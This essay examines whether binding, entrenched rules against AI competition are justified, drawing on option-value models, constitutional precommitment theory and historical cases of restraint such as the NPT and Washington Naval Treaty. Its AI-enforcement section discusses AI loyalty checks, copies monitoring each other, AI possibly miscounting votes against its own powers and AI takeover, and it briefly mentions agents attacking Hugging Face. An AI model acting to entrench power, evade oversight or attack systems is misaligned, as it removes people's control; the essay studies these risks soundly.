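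The simplest case is a rule that reduces the risk of human extinction, since only a surviving civilisation can reconsider its plans. William MacAskill extends the idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, which recommends delaying any event that might force civilisation onto a single path. One such event is a scramble for resources in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first country or company to capture much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. MacAskill suggests restricting claims to resources beyond the Earth, perhaps by requiring international approval. This would take an option away from whoever gets there first, but everyone else would keep a say in how people use space.

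### Why doing nothing is not neutral

In the forest example, doing nothing keeps the choice open. Opponents of an entrenched AI rule could similarly argue that governments should wait, because the rule would be hard to undo and people are learning quickly. This argument assumes that nothing important is lost in the meantime. If competition is eroding values irreversibly, postponing the rule also removes options.

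In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much is still undecided, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. His estimate is a personal judgement, but if it is roughly right, the future will become less open whether or not anyone adopts a binding rule.

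Climate policy raises the same problem. A government can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions, and it can't quickly remove the pollution that builds up if it delays. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a policy costs $2 billion and the government will learn in ten years whether the pollution is very harmful or only mildly so. Acting at once is better by $0.5 billion in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but waiting is better by $87 million once the government takes the possibility of waiting into account. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting at once is better by $162 million. Whether acting or waiting is more cautious therefore depends on which loss is harder to reverse.

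Entrenchment makes the cost of a policy harder to recover. With Pindyck's original numbers, acting at once would be better than waiting if the government could recover more than about three quarters of the policy's cost by repealing it later. A rule that is easy to repeal therefore requires less evidence to justify than one that is hard to repeal. Advocates of entrenchment have to show that the extra protection is worth the lost flexibility.

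### A model with two hazards

A small model shows how a rule could pass that test. Suppose that without a rule, competition has a 2% chance each year of eroding values irreversibly. The probability that this has not happened after 50 years is 0.98^50, or about 0.36.

Now suppose that a rule stops the erosion completely but has two drawbacks. It eliminates 5% of good futures from the start. It also creates a power to enforce the rule, and each year there is a 0.5% chance of irreversible capture, meaning that some group takes over that power and keeps it. The 0.5% is only the risk that the rule adds, since a group might seize control without the rule too. The expected share of good futures still open after 50 years is 0.95 × 0.995^50, or about 0.74. That is about twice the share that would remain without the rule, despite the options the rule removes at the start.

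The rule takes a little over three years to make up for the futures it rules out. Over 50 years, it breaks even if the risk of capture is about 1.9% a year, 0.1 percentage points below the risk of erosion. The gap is small because the 5% loss is spread over 50 years. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether capture or erosion is more likely, and nobody has measured either risk.

These are the results after 50 years if one assumption changes at a time:

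| Change to the model | Share still open without the rule | Share still open with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Capture risk is 2% a year | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| The rule only lowers the erosion risk to 1.5% a year | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Eroded values have a 5% chance of recovering each year | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| The erosion risk is either zero or 4% a year, with equal probability | 0.56 | 0.74 |

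A rule that binds only some competitors might reduce the risk of erosion without eliminating it, as an American law would if Chinese developers carried on as before. In this model, the rule would have to reduce the risk by at least about 30% to be worth having.

The possibility of recovery is a more serious problem for the argument. With a 5% yearly chance of recovery, the rule's advantage almost disappears, and over a longer period it becomes a disadvantage, because capture is still permanent. According to a comment on *Multilateral lock-in*, particular forms of competition rarely last, which is a reason to expect recovery. European countries fought each other for centuries, but most now cooperate in the European Union.

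The meaning of "irreversible" is also unclear. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether an effect would fade by itself and whether people could undo it if they tried. Lost privacy might return after a change in the law, but it's much harder to see how people could regain control from AI systems that no longer need them.

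Uncertainty about the rate of erosion also weakens the case somewhat. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 4%, the average is still 2%, but the future has a 56% chance of staying open without a rule, because in half of the cases there is nothing to protect against. Using a best guess of 2% in the model therefore overstates how much the rule helps.

Even a good rule only delays the loss of options. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, also writing for Forethought, point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should expect to end up in one eventually. After 500 years, the rule in the model leaves only about 8% of good futures open. To do better, people would have to use the delay to make capture less likely, or to learn enough to choose well.

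### Counting futures and weighing them

In the model, all good futures are equally good. If a few are actually far better than the rest, the 5% that the rule closes off might include the best ones. The rule does worse than no rule if that 5% contains more than about 53% of the total value. This condition is hard to meet, but someone who thinks nearly all the value lies in a small number of outcomes can't dismiss it.

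Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Bostrom's view that people who care equally about all times should concentrate entirely on reducing existential risk, the risk of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. That exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures fell into two groups, one extremely good and one nearly worthless. Counting futures would then work fairly well, because all those in the good group would be about equally valuable. If futures vary more than that, a rule could prevent every catastrophe and still steer civilisation towards a mediocre future.

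### Who would be left to choose

Keeping options open is worth little unless somebody is able and willing to use them well. This point comes from a debate about extinction, in which some longtermists argue that people who are unsure whether the future will be good should still keep civilisation going, because their descendants can later decide not to settle space, or even to end civilisation. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that this reasoning fails in worlds that go very badly, because their inhabitants would probably lack the power or the motivation to make such a choice. If they had both, their world would be unlikely to have become so bad.

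Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the same objection in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think most of the expected future harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions about settling space than people could make today. Lukas Gloor adds that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds control the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided.

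The objection applies with or without a rule. If the officials who enforce a rule grow complacent or cruel, they may never use the options they are protecting. Without a rule, unrestrained competition may put power-maximising agents in charge, who could have plenty of options but no interest in the good ones.

In the model, the rule leaves about twice as many futures open, so it is the better choice unless it cuts the chance that the people in charge will use them well by roughly half or more. For example, if that chance is 90% without the rule and 40% with it, the rule is slightly worse, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.33 without it.

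Gloor still gives option value some weight, because later generations will know more about the world and even a careful, well-meaning civilisation might have terrible outcomes left to prevent. But people who accept the objection have a reason to guard against the worst outcomes directly instead of trusting their successors to do it.

### Whose good futures count

The estimate that a rule forecloses 5% of good futures depends on which futures count as good. People disagree about this, and their answers change the result. Hanson, for instance, would mostly accept the values that competition produces. If an eroded future is more than about 59% as good as an open one, having no rule comes out better in the model, even when the capture risk is only 0.5% a year.

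People can still seriously disagree with a rule that is called open-minded. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) criticises MacAskill for promoting moral exploration while showing little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree about both ends and means. A religious community that wants no part in designing new kinds of minds could make the same complaint, as could someone who hopes that humanity will hand over to AI as soon as possible. Either might accept every probability in the model and still reject the rule, because the 5% it rules out includes the future they wanted.

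## Precommitment and constitutional entrenchment

Entrenched laws are harder to repeal than ordinary ones, so advocates of entrenchment have to explain why people today should be allowed to limit what people can decide later. One explanation is that people sometimes know in advance that they will choose badly.

### Ulysses and the mast

Precommitment means binding one's later choices because one expects to make them badly or under pressure. The philosopher Jon Elster developed this idea in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs for release. *The odyssey of Jon Elster* (O'Leary, 1987) describes precommitment as a precaution against predictable weakness of will.

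In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster lists several ways to precommit. People can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay their access to it, or avoid finding out that it exists. None of these works if the person can easily undo it. Anthropic had no equivalent of Ulysses's crew to hold it to its promise to pause, and it later dropped the promise.

Many writers have compared a nation adopting a constitution to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. A country that is calm today can forbid what it might do in a panic, such as imprisoning an unpopular minority. Elster came to doubt the comparison, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly self-binding. He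 points out that Ulysses also restrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

*Ulysses Unbound* quotes an example from Spinoza that fits both views. The Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet no king could repeal an established law. A king who made such a law bound himself for the rest of his reign and his successors for much longer.

### Self-government and disagreement

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that a collection of individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the voting rules were always open to challenge, the losers of every vote could demand another under different rules. Founders who protect the rules from easy change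 therefore make it possible for later generations to act together.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that Holmes's argument supports rules about how people decide, but gives little support to rules about what they may decide. Majority voting leaves every policy open, while a ban on a dangerous kind of AI rules some out. Holmes's argument might still support a ban on AI that could take control of the government from the people, because they could then no longer decide anything.

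Waldron also denies that constitutional limits resemble Ulysses's ropes. Kis reports three of his reasons:

- Panics are short, so a procedure that delayed decisions would deal with them and leave the majority in charge.
- The calm Ulysses and the enchanted Ulysses are one man, and it is clear which of them is thinking straight. A constitution's authors and a later majority are different people who disagree in good faith, and there is no reason to treat the authors' opinion as the community's real one.
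- The crew carry out exact orders. Judges have to interpret abstract principles, so a community that relies on them gives up some of its decisions as well as the job of enforcing them.

Delay is a poor remedy for competition, because the incentive to race may be as strong after a year's wait as before it. Disagreement is the harder problem for advocates of an entrenched AI rule. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay with the same title as Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. For AI that question may have no clear answer, since careful people disagree about almost every risk estimate behind such a rule. Estlund (2000) observes that Waldron gives weight only to reasonable disagreement, so somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable. An objection from a citizen who thinks the danger is exaggerated would surely qualify, though one from a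 company that wants to repeal a safety law purely for profit might not.

Kis accepts that communities disagree in ways that Ulysses could not, but thinks they can still bind themselves. One way of making decisions may produce better results than another even when everyone involved is calm and well-meaning, and people can commit themselves to the better one for that reason. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because their members are a tiny minority of citizens and follow their own judgement instead of exact orders.

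On Kis's view, then, advocates of an entrenched AI rule have to show that a legislature bound by the rule would probably make better decisions than one free to drop it. They can do this without showing that later voters will be irrational.

### The claims of later generations

Thomas Jefferson had a more basic objection, that no generation has the right to bind the next. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use and enjoy it but not use it up. From a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. The majority behind any law would then be gone, so he concluded that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

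Jefferson thought the power to repeal a law was an inadequate substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it. Entrenchment deliberately adds to these obstacles.

Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A debt incurred to repel an invasion, for example, benefits many generations. He also feared that as the 19 years ran out, factions would form, property would lose value, and the country might be left without a government. Good laws would be hard to renew because of the same obstacles that make bad laws hard to repeal. He preferred the usual doctrine that people tacitly consent to laws they don't oppose, though he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb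 on unjust burdens.

A rule that prevents an AI catastrophe resembles Madison's war debt, since it burdens later people but also spares them a disaster. Jefferson's principle also gives it some support, because someone with a usufruct may not ruin the property. A generation that lets competition destroy something irreplaceable limits its successors more than most laws could. However, this argument defends only rules against irreversible losses, and Madison's tacit consent means little unless people who object to a rule have a realistic chance of changing it.

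### Competitors who want their rivals bound

A laboratory that asks for a binding industry-wide rule is not much like Ulysses, because the obstacle it faces is its rivals' conduct. In the earlier game between two companies, a company that breaks the agreement does so deliberately. Its judgment has not failed, and it expects to gain. It accepts limits on itself only to limit its rival. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic from nonstrategic precommitment, and this kind is strategic because its purpose is to change what others do.

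A contract is a closer comparison, but it justifies less entrenchment than a constitution does. The parties to a contract can release each other whenever they all agree, so the comparison supports stopping one competitor from abandoning mutual restraint while the others keep to it, but not stopping all of them from abandoning it together. To justify preventing that too, advocates need another reason, such as the danger to people outside the agreement.

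The contract may also be unfair. A large laboratory can afford a licence that would ruin a small one, so its support for licensing may be closer to restraining competitors than to binding itself. Support is more convincing when the rule would make the laboratory lose its own lead.

### How people entrench rules

The most familiar methods are legal. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, compare several ways of making a constitution hard to amend:

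- **Supermajorities.** An amendment in the United States needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states.
- **Delay.** A Norwegian amendment has to wait until after the next general election, when two-thirds of the new parliament must approve it.
- **Referendums.** Myanmar's 2008 constitution requires one for certain clauses, as well as the votes of 75% of the legislature.
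- **Unamendable clauses.** Norway's 1814 constitution forbids amendments that alter its spirit, and the German constitution puts some provisions beyond amendment altogether.

Treaties usually bind less tightly, because many allow countries to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A longer notice period would give the other members more time to respond, but no treaty can physically stop a country from leaving.

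Rules can also last because powerful people benefit from them. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this functional entrenchment. One of their examples is Social Security, the American public pension system. Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, but the programme gave millions of people a reason to defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt had intended.

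Levinson and Sachs describe three ways politicians can entrench their policies. They can strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, as Wisconsin's Republicans did in 2011 by restricting trade unions that supported Democrats. They can change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration law. Or they can move decisions to a body that favours their side. A coalition that feared for its climate policy could use all three by creating tradeable emission permits whose owners would resist repeal, driving polluting industries abroad, and giving broad powers to a sympathetic agency.

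An AI safety law could work the same way. If it required outside testing, the testing companies would have a commercial reason to lobby to keep it. This might protect the law better than a supermajority rule would, but it could also preserve useless tests. This kind of entrenchment would also attract less legal scrutiny. American courts don't allow legislatures to pass unrepealable statutes, but Levinson and Sachs find that the law mostly ignores functional entrenchment, even when it has the same effect.

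### How long constitutions last

Legal entrenchment often fails. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) studied 792 constitutions adopted by independent states since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average. The paper estimates that half end by age 18, which is close to Jefferson's limit, and that only 19% reach 50.

The average lifespan of constitutions varies widely by region. The legal scholar Jones calculated in 2025 that constitutions have lasted a mean of 43 years in Western Europe and North America, compared with about 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

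Elkins and colleagues attribute most replacements to leaders who want more power than the constitution gives them, often during a war or other crisis. In 1937, for example, Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void and introduced another. Leaders have less reason to replace a constitution if they can change it legally. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder.

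The figures describe how long whole constitutions last, so they don't show that a rule lasts longer if it is easy to change. Elkins and colleagues count a change as an amendment if the country follows its own amendment procedure, and as a replacement if it doesn't. South Korea has overhauled its entire constitution by amendment several times. Norway's constitution is more than 200 years old, but Norwegians had amended it in 67 different years by 2014. An easily amended constitution could therefore survive for centuries but lose the rule its drafters cared about most, while a rigid one might keep that rule until the country replaced the whole document.

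Ginsburg and Melton name two other features that help. One is including many people in writing and approving the constitution, so that they know what it says and will defend it, although Elkins and colleagues found that public ratification helps only in democracies. The other is detail, which makes violations easier to recognise in a crisis and gives particular groups promises worth defending.

An AI rule that listed exactly what it forbade would have the same advantage over a vague duty to be safe, but its details could become obsolete. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs, and limits on computing power might soon look as dated.

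The US Constitution is one exception. It has lasted since 1789 although it is short and very hard to amend. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking.

These lifespans change the result of the earlier model of erosion and capture, which assumed that a rule would last the full 50 years. The survival figures for constitutions roughly match a 3.5% chance of ending each year. If the rule faces that chance, and the 2% yearly risk of erosion returns once it ends, the share of good futures still open after 50 years falls from 0.74 to about 0.51. The share without any rule is 0.36, so the temporary rule achieves about 40% of the gain from one that lasts all 50 years.

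A 96.5% chance of surviving each year is still far above the 56% that two companies needed to sustain restraint in the earlier game. A law as durable as a typical constitution could discourage companies from cheating now, but it probably wouldn't hold back a slow erosion of values for a century.

### Enforcement by AI

Written constitutions depend on people to enforce them. Elkins and colleagues point out that citizens who resist a lawless president together will probably succeed, while anyone who resists alone will suffer for nothing. The text helps because people can use it to judge what counts as a violation, and therefore when others are likely to resist. If people stop caring what the text says, it no longer helps them coordinate.

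AI could take over the work of those people, as in William MacAskill's description of an AGI that enforces a constitution. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains in more detail how an institution might keep such systems loyal to a goal, which could be anything from a ban on certain weapons to a requirement that governments remain democratic. The process might go as follows:

1. The founders discuss difficult cases with an AI until it understands what they want. They store copies in many places and use error correction to keep the data identical.
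2. Other AI systems do the daily work of enforcement. Because experience might change their values, the institution often resets them to an earlier, tested state.
3. When a new kind of case arises, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original and gives them the facts in different ways. The copies compare their conclusions.
4. Copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, in case the new information has corrupted them.
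5. Before a new model replaces an old one, existing systems test it in simulated crises and examine its internal reasoning for signs of disloyalty.

Voting among copies would remove most random errors. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of drifting from the original goal, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.7% of the time, and a majority of nine about once in 30,000 cases. But if training had given every copy the same flaw, they would all make the same mistake and voting would not reveal it.

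Entrenchment enforced by AI differs in kind from entrenchment on paper because it could work without anyone's continued support. Finnveden and colleagues note that past governments fell partly because rulers died, soldiers refused orders, and new generations brought their own opinions. They argue that an institution run by loyal AI systems would be much less exposed to such events. It might even survive a revolution supported by almost the whole population. People who obey a paper constitution give some evidence that they accept it, since enough of them could bring it down by refusing. An automated police force could make people obey whether or not they accepted the constitution, so their obedience would no longer indicate the tacit consent that Madison described.

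An AI that consulted the founders' stored judgement would also be more like Ulysses's crew than any court is. This partly answers Waldron's complaint that judges decide for themselves, but not the complaint about disagreement. It makes the consequences of disagreement worse, because a later majority could no longer hope to reinterpret the rule or appoint different judges. Elkins and colleagues found that courts' ability to reinterpret old texts is one of the things that prolong a constitution's life.

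The founders could allow change through a few approved processes, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. An AI could defend an amendment procedure as faithfully as it would a ban, and could stop a president from cancelling elections. Much would then depend on who could vote and whether the AI would count the votes honestly when they went against its own powers.

The plan also depends on several technical assumptions:

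- AI can do every task that the institution needs to survive, so that it doesn't depend on human soldiers or officials.
- Developers can give an AI the intended goal and confirm that they have succeeded.
- The goal survives learning, or other systems notice when it changes.
- The institution begins with uncontested military and economic power, and can stop anyone else from building an equal.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing goals and defending a dominant institution than about giving AI the right goals and keeping them stable. They expect people could solve those problems with enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution could ban rival systems. Its own AI would then not have to be the most capable, so developers could use slow and expensive methods to make it trustworthy.

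The institution gains that advantage only after it has won. Until then, its builders face the same competition and the same reasons to shorten their tests as everyone else. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that the technology is not yet ready to command a police force. An AI enforcer might one day preserve a safety rule for a very long time, but it can't give its developers the years of restraint they would need to make it safe.

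## Historical attempts to freeze competition or technology

No AI has yet enforced a constitution, but people have tried for centuries to halt competition in trades and weapons by ordinary means. Six well-known attempts help test two premises of the argument, that only durable enforcement can hold competition back and that enforcement can stay narrow. The important details in each case are what the rule froze, who enforced it, how long it held, and what was lost or pushed elsewhere.

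### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Writers on disarmament often cite Japan as a country that gave up a weapon. The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to a summary by Kirkus Reviews (1979), Japanese weaponry was arguably ahead of Europe's in the late sixteenth century, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until Commodore Perry's American fleet arrived. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas still lists a 250-year firearms ban among historical cases of restraint.

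Most of the story is wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, compares it with the work of Japanese historians, who have found that guns were widespread in the countryside. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand in their weapons in 1588, but mainly to stop them from wearing swords, which marked out the warrior class. Peasants kept guns for hunting and for shooting boar and other pests, and often had more than the warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had over 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. In the villages on Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

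The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, restrained the use of guns against people. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to annihilate any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Domains kept registers of guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. Lords and peasants also seem to have tacitly agreed not to shoot each other. That agreement broke down in the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38 but otherwise mostly held. People had less need of weapons anyway, because the civil wars were over and the domains dealt with outlaws.

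This restraint lasted about 250 years under a government that had defeated its rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. It left Japan with outdated weapons. In the early 1850s, Japanese soldiers still relied largely on matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned long before, and Perry's arrival set off a hurried rearmament. The real history suggests that a government can control harmful uses of a technology without abolishing it, but it is little evidence that this would work among competing states.

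### Craft guilds

Guilds were associations of people in the same trade. From the thirteenth century, anyone who wanted to practise a craft or trade in most European towns needed a licence from one. Guilds limited who could enter a trade and often fixed prices, output and techniques. Town and state governments enforced these rules. In 1669, for instance, a court fined a weaver the equivalent of a maidservant's annual wage for letting a female servant weave.

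Guilds and their supporters said guild rules kept out the incompetent and protected customers. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) finds little evidence that they did. Guilds usually punished bad work too lightly to deter it, and wholesale merchants inspected the goods again. Training requirements were loose for insiders. Fewer than a tenth of the masters in the Rouen ribbon-makers' guild had served a guild apprenticeship, while more than half were masters' sons who had skipped it. Most guilds excluded women, Jews and migrants, along with anyone who couldn't pay. In eighteenth-century Paris, the furriers charged even a master's son over nine years' wages to join.

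Some guild masters were inventors, but Ogilvie concludes that guilds slowed innovation overall. Most European states blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on a multi-shuttle frame that guilds had forbidden. Production moved to places where guilds were weak. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small guild-free enclaves. When the wool weavers' guilds of Brno lost control over entry and technology in the 1760s, the industry there immediately began to grow rapidly.

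Other historians, such as S. R. Epstein, have argued that guilds passed on skills and helped inventions spread. Some scholars also think that guilds must have been useful because they were so common and lasted so long. Ogilvie (2008), in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, replied that long survival does not show that an institution is efficient.

Ogilvie argues that guilds survived because their benefits went to a few people who could easily organise, while the much larger costs were spread thinly across customers and outsiders. Rulers enforced the guilds' rules in return for loans, gifts and help with taxation. Only a quarter of the English guilds of 1500 still existed in 1600, but France kept its guilds until 1791, and Austria and several German states kept theirs until the 1860s or later.

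A licensing system for AI laboratories could likewise last because it kept rivals out, whether or not it made anyone safer.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began an expensive competition in battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, told the other delegations that the only adequate way out was "to end it now", as quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. He offered to scrap 13 large American warships still under construction. The offer was convincing because those ships would probably have given the United States the strongest fleet in the world.

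Five countries signed a treaty the following February (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It ended their existing programmes for building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and limited future replacements to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty created no inspectorate. Each navy relied on watching the others, since battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

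The Washington Naval Treaty effectively stopped the construction of new battleships for a decade, but navies turned to large cruisers instead, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After Washington*. The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build. Navies therefore built cruisers up to the size limit, and some secretly exceeded it.

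A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited total cruiser tonnage. By the figures in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, Japan was allowed about 65% of the United States' cruiser tonnage, compared with 60% for capital ships. Japan remained unhappy with its second-class status.

The Washington treaty was due to run until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it for all of them on or after that date by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty lapsed on the earliest possible date. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes how British-American rivalry and then the threats from Japan and Germany strained the system. Germany had never signed the Washington treaty.

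The treaty saved its members a lot of money and probably delayed an arms race by more than a decade. It also shows how a narrow rule can become broader. Limiting one kind of ship made other kinds more attractive, so the governments had to keep adding limits to stop the competition from shifting to those ships.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is meant to freeze the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested a bomb before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep theirs. Other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament in good faith. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear facilities, but it cannot compel a country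 to comply. Enforcement depends on sanctions, diplomatic pressure and sometimes force.

The treaty has done well by its main measure, the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. American promises of protection also helped, because they gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own bombs. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, judges that the treaty has been central to preventing proliferation but that disarmament has proved far more difficult.

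After a 25-year trial period, a majority of members could decide whether to continue the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. But the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that members wanted to make such an important decision by consensus if possible. On 11 May 1995 they made the treaty permanent without a vote, according to the Acronym Institute, with 174 of the 179 members taking part. The decision was part of a package that also included stronger reviews and disarmament principles. Arab states, led by Egypt, had made their agreement conditional on commitments to bring more countries into the treaty and to address Israel's nuclear weapons.

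Once the treaty became permanent, non-nuclear countries lost their strongest bargaining tool, the threat to let it expire. Since then they have had to rely mainly on review conferences, and the last three ended without agreement. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States blocked consensus in 2015, Russia did so in 2022, and a dispute between the United States and Iran prevented it in 2026. The 2015 dispute was over a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, an aim Arab states had bargained for in 1995. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the latest failure on the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

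But an expiry date might have done more harm, because one of these disputes could have coincided with a renewal decision and ended the treaty. Making the treaty permanent protected the ban on new nuclear powers better than it protected the promises that had persuaded countries without nuclear weapons to accept the ban.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It applies the same terms to every member country, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

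The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and Russia did not admit to it until 1992.

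Secrecy was possible because the same equipment and skills can produce vaccines or weapons. A factory's purpose may be impossible to judge from outside, and even inspectors could miss a small programme. Governments negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the talks failed in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support.

The convention has still had some effect, in that no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons. But many countries probably never wanted them enough to cheat. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Most members therefore gave up little by joining, and the ban could not stop a powerful state that wanted the weapons and expected to keep them secret.

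### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments later agreed to eliminate them, and industrial countries largely did so by 1996. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls.

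The agreement made joining attractive. Members could not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the first targets, and a fund paid for much of their switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The protocol is also easy to tighten. Once a chemical is on the list, members can adjust its limits without a new treaty, either by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. This let them start with a modest rule and strengthen it as evidence of harm accumulated and substitutes improved.

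Those substitutes may be the main reason for its success. Chemical companies such as DuPont could lose the market for CFCs and still make money from the replacements. One group of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

Scientists could also detect cheating, because CFCs escape into the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

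### Cases that are easy to overlook

Famous attempts alone could give a misleading impression of how often restraint succeeds. Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. In the early Cold War, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but says many need much more analysis.

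The list includes technologies that people abandoned because they were expensive, seemed unlikely to work or had backers who lost bureaucratic fights. Such cases are weak evidence that people can resist something they badly want. For example, Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries may explain it better. In other cases, public opinion, treaty commitments or concern about risk does seem to have been decisive.

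AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research.
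- Many countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it heavily, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives.
- Drug companies could have tested covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but medical ethics rules discouraged it. The delay may have cost many thousands of lives.

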